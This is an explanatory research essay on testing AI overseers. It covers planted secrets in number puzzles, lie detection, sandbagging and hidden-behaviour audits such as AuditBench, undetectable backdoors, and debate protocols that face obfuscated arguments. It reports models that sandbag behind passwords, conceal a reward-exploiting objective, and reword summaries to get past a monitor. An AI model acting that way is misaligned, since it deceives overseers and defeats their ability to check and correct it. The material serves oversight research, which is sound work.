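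The easiest way to give the AI the secret is to write it into the prompt. The designer then knows that the AI received it, can use a new secret in every round, and can leave it out to see how the AI behaves without it. This is good enough when the overseer sees only the AI's messages, but it is a poor test of an overseer that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The secret is part of that text, so the overseer may just recover it from the activations that encode the prompt. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for tools that inspect models, trains hidden decision rules into its models because a tool could succeed by reading a rule placed in the prompt.

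Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a small set of new examples, puts the secret into the model's weights, where most of a deployed model's knowledge is. It suits the puzzle about squares modulo N because one memorised prime works for any number of rounds, while a seed or a hidden clique works for only one puzzle. But the model has to memorise about 460 digits without a mistake. Training on such narrow material can also change the model in other ways, and an overseer might detect those changes without learning anything about lying.

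The designer can also keep the primes in a private tool that tells the AI whether a given number is a square. The AI would need to run some program anyway, because the test for squares involves arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long. The designer can check a log to see whether the AI consulted the tool and what answer it got. A false statement after a correct answer from the tool is a lie (unless the AI misread the answer), and a false statement made without consulting the tool is a bluff. The AI never holds the primes, so it cannot leak them, and an overseer that reads its activations can find at most the answer. The setup is artificial because the knowledge arrives as a message from outside. A capable model that misled its developers about a piece of code would more likely draw on its own understanding of the code.

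### Checking that the AI has the secret

If the designer asks the AI for the last digit of the smaller prime, a model that doesn't know it will guess right half the time. Asking for the whole prime is better, because the designer can check the answer by dividing N by it, and a model without the secret has no realistic chance of guessing the prime. But a model might recite the prime and still be unable to use it. For the puzzle about squares, the designer should also have the model sort 20 or so fresh numbers into squares and non-squares. A model that guesses would almost never sort them all correctly.

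A correct answer in a separate conversation doesn't prove that the AI was aware of the truth when it made the false claim. The designer can therefore copy the conversation just after the claim, tell the AI in the copy that the exercise is over, and ask it for the true answer. The original conversation continues with the overseer.

Direct questions may fail with a model trained to keep its secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in three kinds of model they had fine-tuned. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an extra instruction in its prompt, written in Base64 (a simple text encoding), but won't reveal it. The third answers questions as though the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender.

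For each kind, they devised a task that a model can do well only by using the secret. The third kind, for example, had to choose between two answers to questions on topics such as health guidelines, where the right answer depended on the user's gender. The fine-tuned models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompts, and much better than ordinary models without it. Sorting numbers into squares and non-squares is the same type of task, since it uses the primes without revealing them.

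The test also needs a control group of models that get the same puzzles and instructions but not the secret. If a lie detector flags these models as often as the ones that were given the secret, it is detecting something other than knowledge of the secret, perhaps a confident tone. Cywiński and colleagues ran a similar control by applying their inspection tools to the ordinary models. The results didn't help an auditor guess the secret, except slightly in the Base64 setting, where the ordinary model could already decode some of the text in its prompt.

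### Getting the AI to say something false

In their work on deception detectors, Smith and colleagues use "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers often cannot distinguish such attempts from simpler behaviour, and their cases show what can go wrong with each way of obtaining a false claim.

The easiest way to give the AI a secret is to tell it what to say. In one case, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer would help them build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter. It may have been inclined to refuse while also following the instruction to give a letter. That explanation is simpler than an attempt to deceive a dangerous user, because the model frequently went on to explain that it was deliberately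 disrupting the user's plan, which would defeat the purpose of deceiving them.

A designer can make an instructed lie more informative by giving the AI the same instruction in every round, which is to persuade the overseer that the smaller prime ends in 3. The claim is true in half the rounds and false in the other half, and only the numbers differ. A detector that responds to the instruction or to persuasive writing will give both halves similar scores.

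Giving the AI a role adds another doubt, because the AI may treat the whole exchange as fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a published test of honesty, the AI plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention" and went on to describe its own posture and expression. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK, but the AI may have been acting a part without trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about a widely used scenario in which the AI plays a trading bot that can hide insider trading from its manager. A puzzle designer can avoid this problem by using a false claim about a number, which needs no story.

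Rewarding the AI whenever the overseer accepts a false claim comes closest to the danger the test is meant to represent. Nobody tells the AI what to say, and it can learn what works on this particular overseer. If it still fails to fool the overseer, that is stronger evidence than a failure by an AI that is only following instructions. But the AI may learn a habit instead of planning to deceive. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have learned to use harsh wording. Reward can also teach an AI to make the same claim every time and ignore the secret, so the designer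 should repeat the check after training.

### What a planted secret settles

A designer who plants a secret knows what is true and what the AI received, and can also establish what the AI believes more easily than in most deception research. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and rarely said anything else under ordinary questioning. The researchers concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, in which case the statement was not a lie. The effect disappeared when they used the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" instead.

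No prompt can change the factors of N, and an AI that has the primes can work out the answer again at any time. The designer should still ask the AI to mislead the overseer rather than tell it that the smaller prime ends in 3, because the AI might take that false statement as a correction.

The secret doesn't reveal why the AI said something false. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One clue is whether it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. A designer could run a similar test on an AI trained by reward, by telling it in some rounds that the overseer already has the primes. An AI that is trying to create a false belief would then have a reason to change its approach, while one that has merely learned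 to say "3" would probably keep saying it. The test would be less informative for an AI acting on instructions, which may keep saying "3" because the designer told it to.

The missing intent doesn't matter if the overseer's job is to judge claims, because the test only measures whether it accepts false ones. If its job is to detect deceptive intent, success against instructed lies shows only that it can detect when an AI is told to say something it knows is false and does so. That is still worth measuring, because an AI that lies to deceive people must also be able to say things it knows are false.

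### Reading activations and interrogating the model

An overseer that has only the AI's unsupported assertions cannot beat the ceiling, because a program without the secret could have written the same messages. But such a program has no evident way to reproduce the internal state of a model that is using the secret, so an overseer that reads this state might do better. In 2023, Mallen, Belrose and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They recovered the correct answers using probes, which are simple classifiers that sort activations into categories such as true and false. Later studies have mostly used models that also resist questioning.

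The logit lens, one of the simplest inspection tools, converts the activations partway through a model into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) applied it to a model that was giving hints about the word "smile". The word became highly probable in layers 30 to 37, although the model never said it.

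In their later study, Cywiński and colleagues compared such tools with forms of questioning. A small auditor model had to guess each secret, given some information about the kind of secret it was. The best technique was to start the secret-keeping model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked well. Auditors using these methods on models that refused to answer direct questions succeeded more than 90% of the time in the Base64 and gender settings, but did much worse with the secret word. Reading activations usually helped too, but less.

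Cywiński and colleagues think the inspection tools did worse because a model can refuse a question without drawing on its secret, which leaves little for a tool to find. The same could happen in a puzzle test, where an AI told to say "3" in every round can do so without looking at the primes. The designer can prevent this by telling the AI to state the opposite of the truth, or to record the true digit in a private note before it replies. The first option gives up the matched instructions, since the AI now lies in every round. The second works only if the overseer cannot read the note.

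### Games in which one team hides and another searches

In an auditing game, one team plants something in a model and another tries to find it. In an early example from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

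That game didn't measure false alarms, because it had no harmless models designed to look suspicious. A later game at the UK AI Security Institute did. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging (hiding their abilities by doing badly on tests). The two sandbaggers performed at full strength only when the prompt contained a password. To prove that each sandbagger had the hidden ability, the red team had to show that the password raised its score on at least one task by ten percentage points or more without giving any help with the task.

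One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Of the three harmless models, one used too many double negatives, one switched between languages, and one, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to test the models, question them and read their activations, but it classified only one of the five correctly. It flagged Oak, but it also gave each harmless model a probability of more than 90% of sandbagging, and it said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It gave Yew a 95% probability of sandbagging, even though Yew was functionally identical to a trusted reference model the team had. The team had expected a larger model to be more capable, and the rules of the game may also have encouraged extreme estimates.

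Probes would have helped the team more on Cedar, where they indicated deception across many tasks. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In a second phase, the blue team could train the models. It fine-tuned some of them on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored Cedar's performance and exposed it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one harmless model but changed its mind about Oak, and finished with two correct out of five. It ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have raised Oak's score on them by 35 percentage points. The method sometimes improved harmless models by ten points or more, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. The game had only two sandbaggers and one blue team, too few to give a reliable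 detection rate.

An overseer with permission to train the AI could try something similar on the puzzle about squares. It can use the public recipe to make practice numbers modulo the same N. The overseer knows the answers for these numbers, and the AI cannot tell the numbers from the designer's. The overseer could reward honest answers about the practice numbers and then ask about the disputed one. It could also train a probe on the AI's true and false claims about the practice numbers. Both methods would depend on the AI having no other way to identify the real question, such as a mention in the conversation of what is at stake.

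### More models, and an automated searcher

Games with human teams are slow, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* replaces the team with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gives it 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour, and trained the models in two ways not to confess. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

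With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another AI model to write many fragments of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate for some models and lowered it for others. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models falsely confessed to misbehaviour.

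The way the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so these scores don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

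In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) took some of these secret-keeping models and trained a second model, the student, to imitate each one's answers to ordinary chat requests. They then questioned the students. Under the most direct questioning, the students confessed 65% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the originals. The student figure is based on the best result from the many training stages they tested. An auditor given three answers and no list of candidates identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 78% of the time for students and 38% for originals. Some students confessed more at first and less later, perhaps because they learned the behaviour before they learned to hide it.

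As a control, they also trained a student on the answers of a model with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, this student appeared to confess at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, the rate reached 16.5%, because a model under pressure to name a secret goal often invents one about keeping users engaged or promoting its maker. A confession from a single model is therefore weak evidence unless the searcher knows how often a model without the planted behaviour would make the same confession.

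### Planted behaviour can be too easy or too hard to find

If the way a secret is planted in a model affects how easily an overseer finds it, a good score may reflect the planting method more than the overseer's skill. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 small models in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military, and used seven training methods for each. They adjusted the training so the models showed a given behaviour about equally often. The success of tools that read activations still varied widely, and no ranking of the training methods held across behaviours and tools. But a behaviour was often harder to find when they blended it into a stage of the model's original training, as might happen by accident, than when they added it afterwards.

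Cywiński and colleagues had a similar experience. In an earlier draft, they fine-tuned the secret-word and user-gender models only on examples related to the secret, and tools that read activations found the word too easily to be realistic. They then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in.

Planting a secret can also make it harder to find, by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando*, which had been trained to give one-word decisions. The quality of their ordinary conversation had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural their reasoning looked to 47%. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, which restored much of what they had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability.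 This is a correlation in very small models, but it suggests that a tool may fail on a planted model because the model is damaged. By their count, none of eleven earlier projects had fully measured whether its models could still hold a normal conversation.

Training a student to imitate a model with a planted secret made the secret easier to find for Prasanna and colleagues but harder to find for Szablewski and colleagues. Prasanna and colleagues questioned the students, while Szablewski and colleagues mostly read their activations. Prasanna and colleagues also mainly used students that shared an origin with the model they imitated, and most of the extra confessions disappeared when the origins differed. Szablewski and colleagues deliberately used students of a different origin.

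To test an overseer that reads activations, a designer should therefore train the secret into several copies of the model by different methods, check that each copy can still do its ordinary work, and report the range of results. Even then, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes, it is unclear whether a tool's success with planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

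### Falsehoods that no researcher planted

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models that already withhold information instead of planting a secret. Some Chinese language models give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, although they occasionally answer correctly. The researchers asked two Qwen models 90 questions about such subjects and compared the answers with facts collected from an uncensored model.

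One of the models revealed 26% of the facts over ten attempts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, none of them about the censored topics, it revealed 73%, so it must have known many of the facts it had been leaving out. The simplest lie detector was to show a model one of its own answers as though another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Asking a model to confess was less reliable, and one of the two models confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

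This realism leaves less certainty about the truth. Another AI model supplied the reference facts and a second model checked them, but either may have made mistakes. The lie detection results also leave out answers on which different measures of honesty disagreed, borderline cases that don't arise with planted numbers.

The self-check should work on a puzzle if the primes are in the AI's weights and the AI lies when it gives its own answers but not when it judges them. If the primes were in the prompt, a fresh copy of the AI would not have them. An AI that aims to mislead the overseer can repeat its false answer when it judges its own work.

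### Reading a clean audit

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if the same method usually finds hidden behaviours when they exist. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and that the auditor never accuses a harmless model. If the auditor finds 58% of hidden behaviours, the best overall rate in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the average for the hardest group of models, the probability falls only to about 8%. False alarms make a clean result even less informative. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three harmless models, so the only model it cleared was a sandbagger.

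Better tools would raise these detection rates, but not for every kind of behaviour. Under cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant some behaviours that no efficient inspection can find, in some cases even with full access to the model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) prove this.

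These theorems concern behaviours planted deliberately by someone with cryptographic skill, and they don't imply that ordinary training produces such behaviours. But someone with that skill could have built the model, so a clean audit of a model from an untrusted developer cannot rule out every hidden behaviour. It can only lower the probability of the kinds that the auditor has shown it can find. An auditor should therefore search models with planted behaviours and harmless decoys, without knowing which are which, and publish its detection and false alarm rates with any clean result.

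## Debate when the argument has a flaw nobody can find

An overseer that questions a single AI has to find the weak point in its argument without help. Debate adds a second AI that wins by finding it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems against each other in a zero-sum game. Each gives an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information.

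In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of objections and replies, not a full comparison of the two places. But if both debaters made their best reply at every turn, the loser had no better line of argument available, so the outcome of this line is also evidence about the lines the judge didn't see.

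This works only if, in such a game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to show whether that is true in any particular setting. By 2020, people had found, in debates with each other, a kind of lie that seems no harder to tell than to refute.

### What very powerful debaters can prove

Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. The true numbers are 95 and 73, so she has to misstate at least one of them to reach 170. If she says 95 and 75, Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that in two. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

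Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge who reaches the right answer when both debaters play as well as possible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP (the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates) and probably much more. Chen and colleagues point out that, unlike Shamir's theorem, this one still holds when the calculation consults an oracle such as human judgement.

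The judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a calculation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, then the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation of a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob chose and 3 to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that for every problem a fast judge can settle by debate, the judge needs to read only about log n bits, up to a constant factor, where n is the length of the question.

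These theorems assume the honest debater has unlimited computing power. A debate about how many primes there are below a 300-digit number would last about 1,000 rounds, which is manageable. But the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for finding the true counts takes about 10¹⁵⁰ steps, which no AI could carry out. They described the theorem as an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. If the debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can exploit what its opponent cannot compute.

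### A lie that is easier to tell than to refute

Alice claims that N = 10,403 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 102. Alice breaks her claim into four smaller ones: N has no factor from 2 to 26, none from 27 to 51, none from 52 to 76, and none from 77 to 101. If all four are true, N is prime. But N is 101 × 103, so the last claim is false.

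Bob can show that N is not prime without finding a factor. If N were prime, dividing 2^(N − 1) by N would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder for 2¹⁰⁴⁰² is actually 9,296, which a computer can work out with 13 squarings and a few doublings. Both debaters can run this test, so both know that one of Alice's four claims is false.

For a number this small, Bob can also find the false claim by trial division. If N is the product of two 300-digit primes, the quick test still takes only about 2,000 squarings, but Bob would have to know roughly where a factor lies to choose which interval to challenge. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the false claim, and Alice then divides that interval into four more. Getting down to a single number takes about 500 rounds, and Bob would have to guess right every time. Winning is as hard for Bob as factoring N, even though Alice's side of the debate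 is easy.

Alice must choose the boundaries carefully. Anyone who knows that both factors of 10,403 have three digits can tell that the claim about the last interval is the false one, because no other interval contains a three-digit number. In the full-size problem, she would place the boundaries so that a factor is equally likely to fall in each interval.

This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that one step is false but neither side can find it. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, using factoring as an example. They noticed that Alice can make the same complaint as Bob. His case depends on a proof that the quick test works, and she can say that this proof must contain a mistake she can't find. A judge who checks a few steps of each argument will almost certainly find them all correct.

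Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a real debate. The judge could learn that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. The judge would then be suspicious that Alice can't find a mistake in Bob's proof, but not surprised that Bob can't find one in hers. Bob's proof is also short enough for the judge to check in full. Barnes and Christiano were concerned about subjects in which honest and dishonest arguments look more alike.

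### Debates between people about physics

The researchers found the problem by running debates between people. The questions were physics puzzles about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and the judges knew less physics than the debaters. The first judges, hired online, were often careless. Later judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the puzzles would be hard for them.

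As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every physics question they were studying. The debater starts with a smaller claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports both parts in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many plausible but false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

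The honest arguments in these debates were also long and would also fail if any one step failed, so these traits don't show that an argument is flawed. Two of the honest arguments had already reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' confidence in a basic claim never differed by more than about 100% against 96%, but if 30 independent steps are each 96% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

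A reader of their post suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. That may help when the reasons for suspicion are easy to state, as they are with factoring. But an expert who has solved many physics problems may distrust an argument only because its approach feels messier than it should. The expert can't turn that experience into steps for a layperson to check.

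This is suggestive evidence from a small number of cases. The researchers had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. It was also less clear how much obfuscation helped in freer debates, because a dishonest debater could already be vague or change the subject. Still, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the things debate would need before developers could rely on it.

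Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for flaws, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false. Most proposed repairs restrict debate to one of these two kinds of argument.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses short arguments. Alice must write out her whole calculation, including how she expects a human to rule wherever it needs human judgement. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

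This defeats the lie about N. To show that a 600-digit number is prime by ruling out factors, Alice would have to write down far more divisions than any computer could perform. If the number were only 10,403, she could list all 100 divisions, but Bob could repeat them and find that 101 divides 10,403 exactly. Bob can show that N is not prime in only about 2,000 lines of squaring, and Alice can check each line.

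People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol treats each human judgement as a random draw. Alice states the probability of each judgement, and if Bob objects, the judge asks several people. Small errors in these probabilities must not change the final result much. The average of a thousand survey answers meets this condition because one wrong answer hardly changes it, but whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because one wrong answer reverses it. If an error in the probabilities changes the chance of the final result by at most K times the error, the protocol needs about K² human judgements. The judge accepts a true claim from an honest debater at least 60% of the time and a false claim at most 40% of the time, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

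The drawback is that somebody has to write the full argument. An AI that writes a large program would have to explain why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The AI may correctly judge that the program works but be unable to spell out its reasons at a manageable length in steps that a person could check.

### Challenging a debater with solved problems

When Alice says that an interval contains no factor, she implies that she can tell. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested letting Bob test this. Bob multiplies two primes and gives the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. He asks the copy which interval contains a factor, and he can check the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy is wrong or says it doesn't know, Alice probably couldn't check the intervals for N either.

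Bob must be able to make related problems with known answers, and Alice must not be able to tell these problems from the one in dispute. This isn't possible for every kind of problem. For example, a hash function scrambles its input into a short output, and finding an input that gives all zeros can be so hard that Bob can't make a solved example. If the required output can vary, he can pick an input first and announce its output as the target.

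The proposal came without a theorem, partly because it is unclear when two problems are similar enough for failure on one to count against a claim about the other. For example, if the designer of a planted test has given Alice the factors of N, she knows exactly which interval contains one, but a copy of her would still fail on Bob's product, which has different factors. The challenge is more reliable when the same trapdoor works for both problems. The interactive proof that a number is not a square has this property, because the overseer makes every challenge with the same N and already knows the right reply if the AI's claim is true.

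### Estimates instead of objections

Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025) presents a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, as before, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one to pursue and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong.

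Suppose N is too large to factor. Bob says that exactly one of Alice's four claims is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 if the claim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. If she doesn't know where the factor is, she will gain three times out of four and lose once, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob has not found the false claim.

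The protocol's guarantee, set out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), has two conditions. An honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates can't greatly change the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × e of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability e of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its q claims to be true has ρ = q. If two-thirds of a large set of studies find that a drug works and the conclusion depends on the majority, ρ is only about 4, however many studies there are.

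The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so once an honest Alice catches Bob in a bad estimate, she wins back more than she has lost. With d rounds, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d + 1) per debate on average. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob of limited size can keep her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. A developer can therefore judge how truthful Alice is from her average payoff, but can learn little from it about any single debate.

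Bob's estimates can be inaccurate, as long as Alice can't distinguish them from the truth when averaged over many questions. In the proof, Bob starts with even odds on everything. Whenever Alice can tell his estimates from the true answers, the proof adjusts them to remove that clue, and a limited number of adjustments is enough. But nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The theorem establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds him. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims. This factor is about 4,000 for four claims and a billion for ten.

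A lack of stable arguments makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim because it can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. The definition of stability is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined it in a way that made the main theorem incorrect, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

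### Arguments that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes stability a rule of the debate. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob then checks how few errors would overturn her conclusion. If the argument is too fragile, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues on that claim.

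Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 papers support a claim because 66 of them do. If most of them actually don't, at most 49 support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding an error is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If Alice instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In that case, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

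Bob can do the same for any way of combining the smaller claims. He gives each claim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the claims is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, the same number as in the definition of stability. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

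Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With five rounds, 99 smaller claims in each, and ρ limited to 4, the full argument has 9.5 billion basic claims, but Bob catches a liar at least once in 1,024 debates on average. About 4,700 debates are enough for Bob to catch a given lie with 99% probability, and each needs only one human judgement. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses. The guarantee applies to each question separately and to every strategy Alice might use, including one that relies on a secret. Bob needs to understand the structure of her argument, but he doesn't need to know which claims are true.

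Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. If every part of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any method that makes m human judgements, there is a set of true answers that makes the conclusion false but lowers the method's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. In the five-round example with ρ equal to 4, being right 99% of the time takes at least 1,003 judgements. This limit holds even if the judge sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help.

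The bound assumes that the only way to learn about a basic claim is to ask for a judgement on it. It does not apply to whether N is prime, because the quick test settles that by calculation. But when a conclusion depends on a million separate human judgements all being right, any debate must involve checking a large share of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematics and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

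### Planting the false step

Irving has said that later experiments on scalable oversight, with or without debate, were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that the field needs more datasets for detecting them. Planted problems can provide these datasets, because the designer can know which step is false even when neither debater does.

Let the disputed claim be that x is a square modulo N. The designer tells both debaters whether it is true but keeps the primes secret. Alice defends the claim with two steps that involve a second number, y:

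1. If y is a square, then x is a square.
2. If step 1 is true, then x is a square.

Anyone who accepts both steps must accept the claim. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if x is a square, both steps are true. If x is not a square, exactly one step is false, which is step 1 if y is a square and step 2 if it isn't. To find the false step, a debater has to work out whether y is a square, which requires knowing the primes.

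Barnes and Christiano point out that this construction can go to any depth. If the designer splits every step the same way, with a new number each time, ten levels give 1,024 steps. The argument looks the same whether the claim is true or false. All the steps are true if the claim is true, but exactly one is false if the claim is false, and the designer's program can use the primes to find and record that step.

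The designer can also act as the final authority and tell the judge whether one step in each debate is true. If Bob picks the step at random, he exposes a false claim about once in 1,024 debates. One debate can therefore widen the gap between a judge's acceptance rates for true and false claims by only about a tenth of a percentage point. After a single debate the judge should abstain, and a judge who confidently accepts the claim has been swayed by the presentation. Some judges will sensibly reject the argument immediately because the same pattern could support any claim, but they would also reject the true claims.

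A second test can use an argument that survives some errors. The designer publishes 99 numbers, of which either 66 or 49 are squares modulo N, and Alice has to say which are squares and claim that a majority are. The designer gives her the primes, so she can label every number correctly. With the sensitivity limit at 4, she loses immediately unless she claims at least 66 squares. If only 49 are squares, Bob, choosing at random, exposes her at least 26% of the time and will almost certainly catch her within 16 debates. The designer can compare this prediction with what the debaters and the judge do.

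A result tells the designer about a protocol only if the test meets the protocol's assumptions.

| Protocol | What the test must provide | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | A Bob who knows which step is false | The judge can settle one disputed step | Bob didn't use what he knew, or the judge misjudged the step |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A full written argument whose steps both debaters can check | Bob can find an error in a long record, and the judge can confirm it | Bob missed an error within his reach, or the judge misjudged it |
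| Challenges with solved problems | Problems that Bob can make with answers and Alice can't tell from the disputed one | The judge draws the right conclusion when Alice fails a challenge | Alice recognised the challenges, or the judge ignored the results |
| Prover-estimator debate | A Bob who can consult copies of Alice, and enough debates to measure average payoffs | Training has found good enough estimates | Bob's estimates are poor, or Alice can find flaws that he can't allow for |
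| Block-sensitivity debate | A stable argument, and an authority that settles one step per debate | The participants can carry out the protocol | Somebody departed from the protocol, since the theorem covers every strategy of Alice's |

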